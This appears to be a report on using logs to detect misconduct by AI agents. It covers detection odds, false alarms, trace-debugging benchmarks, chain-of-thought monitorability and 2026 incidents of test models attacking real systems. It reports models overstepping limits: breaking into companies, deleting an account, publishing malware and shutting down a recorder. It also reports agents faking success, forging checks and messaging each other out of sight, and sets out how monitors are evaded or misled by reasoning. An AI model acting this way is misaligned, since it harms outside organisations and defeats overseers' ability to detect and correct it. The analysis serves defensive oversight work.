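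An investigator can infer a lot about why an agent acted from evidence outside the log. If the agent refunded a double charge, the shop should have a record of charging the card twice, and the customer should have complained. If neither happened, the payment is suspicious, even if its log entry looks in order. The log shows the investigator which payment to check and where to look.

### Who writes the record

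The agent, the infrastructure around it, and the system it acted on can each record the same action, but their records are good evidence of different things.

| Writer | Example from the refund | Good evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its note that it refunded a duplicate charge | What the agent reported, including its stated reason | The agent may be wrong or dishonest |
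| The surrounding infrastructure | The gateway's entry for the payment call | What the agent requested, for whom, and whether the bank allowed it | Covers only what passes through it, and the bank controls it |
| The system acted upon | The payment network's record of the transfer | What happened to the money | Rarely shows who instructed the agent or why |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an invented example of a firm that states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside. The firm's policy requires an authorisation server to hold an approval naming the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a log, and the three logs together are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

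For one email, all three logs match. The server recorded an approval four seconds before the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same address. For a second email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window, and the gateway's log shows the delivery, but the server's log has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's statement. For a third, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether the email complied.

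The case also shows that records can disprove good conduct much more easily than they can prove it. A single unapproved email contradicts the statement, but to support it, the firm has to show that the records captured every email in the period and that each one complied. Even then, the records can't show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a way to make the third kind of record much stronger. Whenever an agent calls an outside service, the service signs a receipt for what it received and returned. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that allows additions but not changes. Neither the agent nor the company running it holds the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the result, so the owner needs a separate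 copy of the contents to interpret it.

Figuera concedes that there is no receipt if the agent doesn't call a service, that services could collude with the operator, and that services have no commercial reason to issue receipts today. The bank would benefit from a signed receipt, but the payment company would have to build the system that produces it. Large banks could require receipts in their contracts, but a small firm could not and would depend on whatever the large banks had already obtained.

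### How the steps multiply

Each step from recording an act to recognising it as wrong loses some cases, and the losses compound. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Step | Share that passes | Bad acts left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 95% | 950 |
| Kept | 90% | 855 |
| Examined | 10% | 86 |
| Recognised | 50% | 43 |

A bad act therefore has about a 4% chance of being caught, even though 86% of such acts are recorded in the bank's files. The calculation leaves out how long detection takes, and some of the 43 would be caught only after the money was gone.

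Improving the weakest step raises the chance most. If the bank bought perfect recording and perfect storage, the chance would rise only from 4.3% to 5%. If it examined everything and changed nothing else, the chance would rise to 43%. Tamper-evidence improves the second row of the table. A firm that has already reached 90% there gains far more by reading its logs than by strengthening their cryptography. Most of the market's effort and most of the law's detail concern the first two rows.

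Even a mediocre monitor should eventually catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, if each bad act has an independent chance of discovery. For example, if that chance is 4.3% and the agent commits fifty bad acts, the monitor would catch at least one of them about 89% of the time (1 − 0.957^50).

### Why fifty chances may be only one

It is reasonable to assume that the chance of detecting one act is independent of the others when an agent is mistaken, because its errors occur in many different places, but not when it is evasive. Fifty acts by one evasive agent in front of one monitor share most of the circumstances that affect detection, so if the monitor doesn't flag the first act as wrong, it probably won't flag the fiftieth.

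Suppose instead that the 50% in the last row means that the monitor recognises half of all kinds of misconduct, and the agent keeps to one kind. Fifty acts then have about a 99% chance of revealing the misconduct if the monitor can recognise that kind, and no chance if it can't. The overall chance is 49% instead of 89%, and further acts could never take it above 50%. If the bank also records, keeps and examines either all fifty acts or none, the chance falls to 4%, so the same four percentages are compatible with anything from 4% to 89%.

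The percentages are also averages over all bad acts. An evasive agent chooses its actions with the log in mind, so its chance of discovery is probably lower, by an amount the bank can't estimate.

Reviewers can recover some of the independence by picking runs at random, so that nothing the agent does affects which ones they read. Using several monitors that work differently also helps, since one may catch a kind of misconduct that another misses. The corroborating records from other organisations restore some independence to the recording step.

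The number of acts also depends on what the agent is trying to do. An agent that sends a customer database to an outsider needs to succeed only once, so the relevant figure is the 4%, and finding out afterwards doesn't bring the data back. A fraud that takes £50 at a time needs hundreds of payments to add up to a large sum. Those payments give the monitor many more chances to catch it, and one discovery lets investigators search the log for the rest, provided the bank has kept it. Logs therefore work much better against slow campaigns than against single decisive acts, which access controls have to prevent.

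### Rare misconduct and false alarms

Software can improve these odds by examining every run, but because nearly all runs are good, most of its flags can still be false. Suppose the bank's agents complete a million runs a year, ten of them bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 0.1% of the good ones. The monitor is right about roughly 99.9% of runs, but it produces nine true flags and about a thousand false ones. Someone who opens a flagged run has less than a 1% chance of finding anything wrong.

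| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they judge an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied it to computer security, using the example of a small office network that produced a million log entries a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting about ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate, since cutting detection from 100% to 70% would lower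 the two-thirds only to 58%.

Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. No one had studied this in computer security, but research on operators in power stations and factories suggested that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If so, the bank's reviewers would stop taking the flags seriously at every rate in the table. Making the monitor more sensitive may therefore weaken a later step in the chain of detection, because reviewers may recognise fewer of the real problems it flags.

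Detection is still possible when bad runs are rare, but it takes a lot of checking. A thousand false flags a year, at half an hour each, would take one person about three months, which a large bank can afford if the nine true flags matter enough. If a slower, more thorough monitor rechecked all the flagged runs, confirming 90% of the true flags and dismissing 99% of the false ones, about eight true flags and ten false ones would remain, few enough for a person to investigate properly. AI models make this second check much cheaper than it was when Axelsson wrote. But the calculation again assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. If both are similar models, the second may wrongly flag the same innocent runs as the first, and both may miss the same bad ones.

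The lack of an alarm is even harder to interpret. In the bank's example, 99.999% of runs are good, so even if a monitor never flagged anything, 99.999% of the unflagged runs would be good. A vendor who reports that almost no unflagged run later proved harmful has therefore shown very little. To find out what a monitor misses, someone has to give it bad runs on purpose and count how many it flags.

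### Whether logging deters

A bank doesn't need to catch an agent that decides against misconduct. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled offenders as people who weigh what they would gain against the likelihood and cost of punishment. The same reasoning applies to any agent that plans ahead and has something to lose. Let p be the chance of discovery that the agent expects, G what it gains if nobody catches it, and L what it loses if somebody does. Misconduct is worthwhile only if

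(1 − p) × G > p × L

If p is 4.3%, as in the earlier example, the agent would refrain only if discovery were at least about 22 times as bad for it as success is good. If the monitor examined every run, p would be 43%, and discovery would only have to be about 1.3 times as bad. Reading more of the log can therefore deter misconduct as well as uncover it. Deterrence depends on how likely the agent thinks discovery is, so a bank can deter more misconduct by examining runs at random and making this known.

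Whether the risk of discovery deters an agent depends largely on whether it has anything to lose. An employee who steals risks losing a job and a reputation, and perhaps going to prison. An agent might be withdrawn or retrained, which matters to it only if its aims reach beyond the current task. Discovery would be a serious setback for an agent that must stay in use for months to get what it wants, but the threat of later retraining gives an agent no reason to hold back if it can achieve its aim before the run ends.

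Deterrence could work better on agents than on people in one respect. A bank that catches one dishonest clerk learns little about the others, but thousands of agents may run on the same model, so one confirmed case could lead the provider to withdraw or retrain them all. A model that cared about what its copies could do later would have to consider the risk that any of them might be caught, which over many acts could be far higher than 4%. This deterrent depends on the bank telling the provider what it found, and on the provider being able to connect it with cases elsewhere.

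Deterrence does nothing about mistaken agents, which don't know they are doing wrong, and probably little about reckless ones, which don't hide what they do. It also makes a clean log harder to interpret, since an agent that behaves well because it expects scrutiny leaves the same entries as one that would behave well anyway. The bank's customers get correct refunds in both cases, so the scrutiny is worthwhile. But after two years without an incident, the bank may conclude that it no longer needs the reviewers, and a deterred agent that learned of the change would have less reason to behave well.

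## Experiments on finding faults in agent records

Since 2025, researchers have been testing how well AI models find faults in agents' traces, mostly to help developers debug agents. People mark the place in a trace where a run went wrong, and the researchers check whether a model can find the same place. Most of these faults are honest mistakes that nobody tried to hide, but a model that misses them will probably do no better at finding misconduct that an agent has hidden.

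### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Who&When, an early test set, contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The task is to name the step that decided each failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports original scores of 25.5% on one part of the set and 8.8% on the other. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried newer models on 126 of the runs. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. The even newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50%.

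In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set models the harder task of identifying both the location and the type of each error in 148 traces, which contain 841 errors. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a later system, Sauron, which reads a trace in small pieces and checks each of its own claims against the source before relying on it. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found the place and type of 44% of the errors in TRAIL's research tasks, but only 10% in its software tasks. The same model found 22% and 4% when it read each trace in a single pass. Careful reading evidently helps a lot, but it costs about twice as much and still misses most of the errors.

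*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAVERSE, the largest recent set of naturally occurring mistakes, built from 1,423 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The researchers also trained a much smaller model on labelled runs, and it did better than all six. A bank could train a similar model on its own agents' mistakes, but it would have no labelled examples of concealment it had never noticed.

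| Test set | Runs | What the reader must find | Best score by a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original results | 184 | Decisive step | 25.5% and 8.8% on its two parts |
| Who&When, 2026 results | 126 | Decisive step | 45–50% |
| TRAIL, original results | 148 | Place and type of every error | 11% |
| TRAIL with Sauron, 2026 | 148 | Place and type of every error | 44% (research), 10% (software) |
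| TRAVERSE, 2026 | 1,423 | First mistake | 27% (software), 32% (computer use) |

People supplied the correct answers for these sets, so there is no separate human score to compare with the models'. The nearest substitute is how well annotators agree with each other. Rahman and colleagues had two people mark each run independently, and their agreement on the first mistake was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. People therefore agree fairly well about where a run went wrong, but reasonable people will differ on some of a model's "errors". The human answers aren't always independent of the models either, since annotators for the test set in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) saw suggestions from three leading models before they decided.

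A bank's reviewer has an easier task in one respect, because they only need to flag the right run to start an investigation. But Who&When contains only failed runs, so its readers already know something went wrong. TRAVERSE also includes successful runs, and on these sets all six models were unreliable at deciding whether a run had failed. Some flagged too many successful runs, and others missed failures.

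Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the responsible action. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the older model GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of one group of Who&When runs but the right step in only 6.9%. If several of the bank's agents had handled a refund, such a model might well identify the agent at fault but pick the wrong action.

### What missing parts of a record cost

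Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much harder it is to explain a failure from an incomplete record. They collected full traces of 220 failed runs, including everything each agent received, and compared how well the failures could be explained with the full traces and with parts removed.

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
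| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs, configuration or system design | 54% | 17% |

A compliance log that records only actions would have a similar gap. It might show that refunds-agent-07 paid £240 but omit the complaint or the customer file that led to the payment. Judging by these results, an investigator could usually still identify the responsible agent, but would have much more trouble finding the decision that caused the failure.

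Chen and colleagues re-ran the system from a suspect step and tested whether a change there altered the outcome, which raised the score for identifying the right step to 33%. The bank could do this only if it had recorded the model version and settings and the provider still offered that version.

Even a complete trace isn't always enough to find a fault. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 runs by a personal-assistant agent and paired each with a sound run. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and only 2% of the sound ones. It could inspect the trace and the files and data the agent left behind, which mattered most when the agent's account contradicted them. In one group of faults, the agent tried to save a change but the data stayed the same. Sauron caught all of these, whereas another judge that saw the full trace but not the data flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones.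 For the refund agent, this is a good reason to compare the gateway's log with the case database and the payment network's record.

Sauron checks a run against criteria that someone has written, such as whether a saved total matches the account data. This works well for confirming that an agent did what it was supposed to do, but it could miss something extra that an evasive agent did if no criterion mentions it. The 97% therefore shouldn't be read as a general detection rate.

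### Harm in runs that look successful

Developers often judge a run by whether the agent completed the task, and may never read the trace if it did. Rahman and colleagues audited 2,518 runs, including those that passed, and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. In one run scored as solved, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment. A search for suspicious patterns in the text missed 77% of the unsafe actions, which suggests simple rules for scanning logs would also miss most unsafe actions.

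In another run, the agent shut down the program recording its session, and the task still counted as solved. Rahman and colleagues discuss this alongside agents that cleared files or freed resources to keep working, so the shutdown looks more reckless than evasive. Either way, access controls should have prevented the agent from accessing its own recorder.

Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic test. These cases are closer to evasion than anything else in the benchmarks, because the agent produced false evidence without being told to. But they don't show how well a monitor would catch an agent that planned its deception to get past that monitor.

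### Adding the reasoning to the actions

Researchers can find out what a log of actions leaves out by giving one monitor only the agent's actions and another the chain of thought as well. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, introduced tests that later researchers have reused. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds. In the first, the monitor has to detect an outside influence on the model's answer. In the second, it has to identify the steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied. In the third, it has to predict something about the answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task that it lacks the information to finish.

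*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains the usual score, called g-mean²:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its specificity is zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

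The score gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, although false alarms matter much more where misconduct is rare, as at the bank. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores 0.89, and so does one with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but the second would raise about ten times as many false alarms.

How much a monitor benefits from seeing a model's reasoning depends heavily on the behaviour being monitored. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that pass information through the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors that saw only actions scored much lower overall than monitors that saw the reasoning, but the average hides large differences between tests. For one model, the action-only score was about 96% on a test of legal judgement but only 4% on each of the tests labelled health and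 safety. A log that records only actions could therefore be nearly sufficient for detecting one kind of problem and almost useless for another.

With agents, too, the reasoning is most useful when a plan appears nowhere else. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the reasoning helped monitors when an agent mentioned a hidden task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls.

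OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to a model's reasoning. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that the companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, so nobody can rank their models by how much the reasoning helps a monitor. That makes it hard for a bank to estimate what it loses by logging only an agent's actions. The loss is probably larger than the research suggests, because a monitor in these tests can read each action in full, while a log that met only the IETF draft's minimum could omit a payment's amount and recipient.

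### When the reasoning reveals less

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessors, even for full-context monitors, which read both its reasoning and its actions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

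Davies and Bearman report that Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models too, though its reasoning remains readable and the company saw no spontaneous attempts to obscure it.

If this continues, the gap between action-only and full-context monitoring will shrink, and action logs will look better by comparison even though they are no more informative. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that developers publish both scores and the difference between them.

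OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade monitors when it had reason to. In most of these tests, the researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. They concluded that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors that read their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. They found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

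Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, even without an instruction to hide anything. Shorter reasoning isn't misconduct and may have a harmless explanation, but it means that a test in which the model is unaware of the monitor may overestimate how much the monitor will reveal in practice. A bank that announced its monitoring to deter misconduct might get less informative reasoning.

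### Whether written reasoning reflects the real reasons

Readable reasoning can still mislead. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. Or it may need to write at length to reach an answer, even though the words don't describe how it got there. It could also encode its real reasoning in innocent-looking text.

Each of these problems needs its own test. To detect after-the-fact justification, researchers add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. They can also alter the reasoning to see whether the answer gets worse, or reword it to see whether the exact wording matters. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of such tests. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its internal evaluations, but less in more powerful models.

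*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a fault that an auditor would find difficult to spot. The researchers asked models to stay faithful to source documents. In 65.1% of its reasoning chains on one set of documents, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation before giving an unfaithful answer. This reasoning could look responsible to a reviewer, who would see the problem only if they knew that the model had been instructed to report the source faithfully. Anthropic's transcripts omit the system prompt, so a reviewer who relied on them might not have those instructions. The older GPT-4o more often disregarded the source without mentioning this in its reasoning.

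*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases in which a model needed to write out its reasoning to complete a task but left out factors that strongly influenced its answer. Some researchers had hoped that written reasoning would be trustworthy on such tasks. The study covered harmless behaviour in models much smaller than the leading ones, so it shows that such omissions can happen, but not how often they would in a commercial agent.

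*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions agents stated in their reasoning with what they then did. The measured rate of mismatches varied about tenfold depending on whether a program guessed the stated decision from the text or the agent marked it explicitly. A vendor's claim that reasoning matches actions 99% of the time therefore means little unless the vendor explains how it measured the match.

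An agent's written reasoning is much stronger evidence against it than in its favour. If refunds-agent-07 writes that it will split a payment to avoid review, and then does so, the bank has good evidence that it evaded review on purpose, but if it writes that it is correcting a duplicate charge, the bank still needs to check with the shop. This evidence is mostly available only to the provider or to firms that run their own models, because the leading providers don't show customers the original reasoning.

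### Planted faults and concealment that a model chooses

Researchers often plant faults in agent records because they then know exactly where the faults are. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to *Who&When*, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting a fault. With this method, researchers can test monitors on a much larger scale than human labelling allows.

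A monitor that finds planted faults may not find natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compared two methods with almost the same overall accuracy, 62.0% and 60.7%. The first was 14 points better on planted faults and 24 points worse on natural ones. A buyer who saw only the results on planted faults would choose the worse method for natural ones.

Planting faults can also leave clues. Zhao and colleagues planted faults by editing records of which steps depended on which, then found that a simple rule could detect every edit from an inconsistency the editing had created. They did not count results from that test as evidence of a monitor's ability. An evasive agent would be unlikely to leave a clue that is so easy to detect.

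Telling a model to hide something makes a test more like the real problem, because the model can adapt its behaviour to the monitor. OpenAI's adversarial tests do this. They can show what a model is capable of, but not how often it would hide something without being asked, or whether it would use the same methods if it did. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

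Long, realistic tasks with a hidden objective are harder to study outside the large AI companies. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete such tasks reliably enough for its experiments. Much of the independent evidence on reasoning therefore comes from shorter problems, in which a model has little chance to spread misconduct over many ordinary-looking steps.

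Tests of commercial tools can have the same limitation. Deepchecks, a company that sells software for evaluating AI agents, tested its own system on TRAIL. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) reported in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* that about 62% of the errors the system flagged in research tasks, and 64% in software tasks, matched the annotators' labels for both place and type. These figures are the shares of flags that were right. They aren't comparable with Sauron's 44% and 10%, which are the shares of all errors found, because a tool whose flags are mostly right can still miss many errors. TRAIL also contains mistakes that agents made while trying to do their jobs, so the result isn't evidence that the software would catch an agent concealing a payment.

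Sauron's developers, who include researchers at the data company Scale AI, came somewhat closer to testing misconduct. Their planted faults included fabricated claims and shortcuts by agents that appeared to know they were being evaluated. But the researchers designed those faults themselves, and the agent could not adapt to Sauron. A bank choosing a compliance tool should ask for results from a test in which an agent knows what the log records, has a reason to hide something and can choose how. The vendor should report how many hidden acts the tool found and how many honest runs it flagged.

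## What records revealed in the AI incidents of 2026

Between January and July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had transcripts of the runs, including the models' original reasoning, which its customers can't get. Few banks have such good records of their own agents. Even so, Anthropic took about seven months to discover the first incident, and it found the others only after a rival's disclosure prompted it to look.

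### Seven runs that nobody had read

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access through a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs such tests for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) counts seven runs in which a model attacked real systems, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In the most aggressive of the four, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

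On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts on 23 July, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest dating from April. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months before the company looked for it.

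Anthropic tried to notify all three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity either.

In this first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a batch. The company discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find this incident if it hadn't been preparing its records for an outsider.

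Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of test and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic had no more incidents of this kind, but the first scan would have discarded transcripts of any misconduct that left no such signs.

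The failure was in examining the records. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had covered internal coding agents but had largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The company had monitored some high-risk tests, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact.

Small samples are a poor way to find a handful of bad runs. If a company reviews a random 1% of its runs, it has about a 7% chance of including at least one of seven bad runs (1 − 0.99^7). Reviewing 10% raises the chance to only about 52%, and the reviewer must still recognise that something is wrong.

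Keeping the transcripts for a long time did help, since the January transcript still existed in August.

### Replaying the incidents through monitors

Anthropic later tested which of three monitoring systems would have caught the first three incidents. None had been active during the tests in which the incidents occurred. Anthropic's cyber classifiers screen customers' use of Claude for signs of cyberattacks. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks each action before it runs and can block it. In the offline monitor, Claude Opus 4.8 reads stored transcripts, and a second filter checks what it flags.

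| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

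The cyber classifiers would have ended all three runs almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack. This is reassuring about ordinary use, where the classifiers are on, but less useful for tests of hacking ability. Anthropic leaves them off in those tests because the assignment is to attack a practice machine, and the classifiers flag so much of that work.

Auto mode did well on two incidents but poorly on the third, which involved an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and that auto mode had instructions not to block an exercise's intended activities. Auto mode might also miss an evasive agent, which would try to make its actions look like the assigned work, since the research model's actions looked that way apparently without it trying.

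The most troubling result is the offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5, which had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated this as true and classified the activity as permitted. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

The run had nearly 1,900 actions, so flagging 1% of them would produce about 19 flags. But if the monitor also flagged 1% of harmless actions, any run of similar length would produce about as many, and reviewers would have no reason to pick out this one.

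A bank could have the same problem. If refunds-agent-07 wrote that a payment was correcting a duplicate charge, a monitor reading this might approve a payment it would otherwise have flagged. The agent could mislead the monitor this way without lying, if it had convinced itself that the explanation was true.

Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, however. The offline monitor caught the internal research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm it had caused. Nothing in the tool calls or their results triggered a flag. It would be better to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm. That would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms, but it would have caught both incidents.

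Anthropic also reports that the blocking monitors it built after the incidents catch these behaviours reliably. This result is weaker evidence because Anthropic designed the monitors to detect this kind of behaviour. The test replayed finished transcripts, so the models mostly had no chance to react to being blocked. In a limited number of trials, Mythos 5 could continue after auto mode blocked it. It often tried a similar action, and auto mode blocked it again.

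### Two readings of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, and their reasoning often described real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because of a false belief.

Six weeks later, Anthropic revised this view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic had the same transcripts as before, but it had since run experiments on the models that produced them.

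Researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was working on a real system. They showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The model could evidently read the evidence correctly, but its earlier actions and writing in the run led it to read the same evidence differently.

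They then restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, and edited the record to make the internet look more clearly real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued in about 45% of reruns either way. If a false belief had been driving its actions, correcting it should have made more difference. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by the planned route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of reruns.

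The model's answers to questions were also inconsistent. When researchers interrupted the run to ask whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. When they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, it did so 27% of the time. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, and it found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. But the difference is a bad sign for any method that depends on asking agents to explain themselves.

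Opus 4.7, by contrast, plainly acknowledged in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Stronger evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which it engaged with the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was read-only. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the engagement completely.

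The internal research model seemed to behave best, because it stopped when it identified its target as real. In most reruns from that point, though, it continued the attack. Its good behaviour may have been luck, which nobody could have learned from the original transcript alone.

These experiments require access to the model as well as the log. Anthropic could restart the runs, edit them and use interpretability tools to infer what the model was representing internally. A bank with an archived transcript could do none of this without its provider's help. If it had to decide whether an agent was mistaken or reckless, it would be in Anthropic's position on 30 July and could easily make the same error.

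### Who noticed in the other cases

OpenAI's incident involved far more agents and became public much sooner. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to May, when agents in training began leaving each other messages in an internal software store. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet. The leaders who handled an outage of the store on 4 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff repaired the store and restarted the tests, and the agents built a new message board within days.

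OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security systems flagged unusual use of credentials on 19 July, and the company connected this to Hugging Face the next day, about a week after Hugging Face had noticed the attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected its own incident in about three days. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) documents 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour.

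| Incident | Who noticed | From which records | How long after it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Stored transcripts | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | Stored transcripts | About 7 months |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Activity on its own systems | About 2 days |
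| The same attack, as seen by OpenAI | OpenAI | Alert on unusual use of credentials | About 8 days |
| AISI | AISI's security team | General network monitoring | About 3 days |

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

The organisations running the agents discovered incidents fastest through ordinary security monitoring of networks and credentials, which wasn't designed for AI agents. Anthropic's transcripts were the most detailed records but led to the slowest discoveries, because they were stored for someone to read later. This doesn't prove that network monitoring is better, since an attack by hundreds of agents is easier to notice than a single run, and AISI's agent used a tool that security teams commonly watch for. Once the alert went off at AISI, the detailed record of the agent's actions let staff understand the problem almost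 immediately. The two kinds of record work best together, because an alert prompts staff to check the detailed record for what happened.

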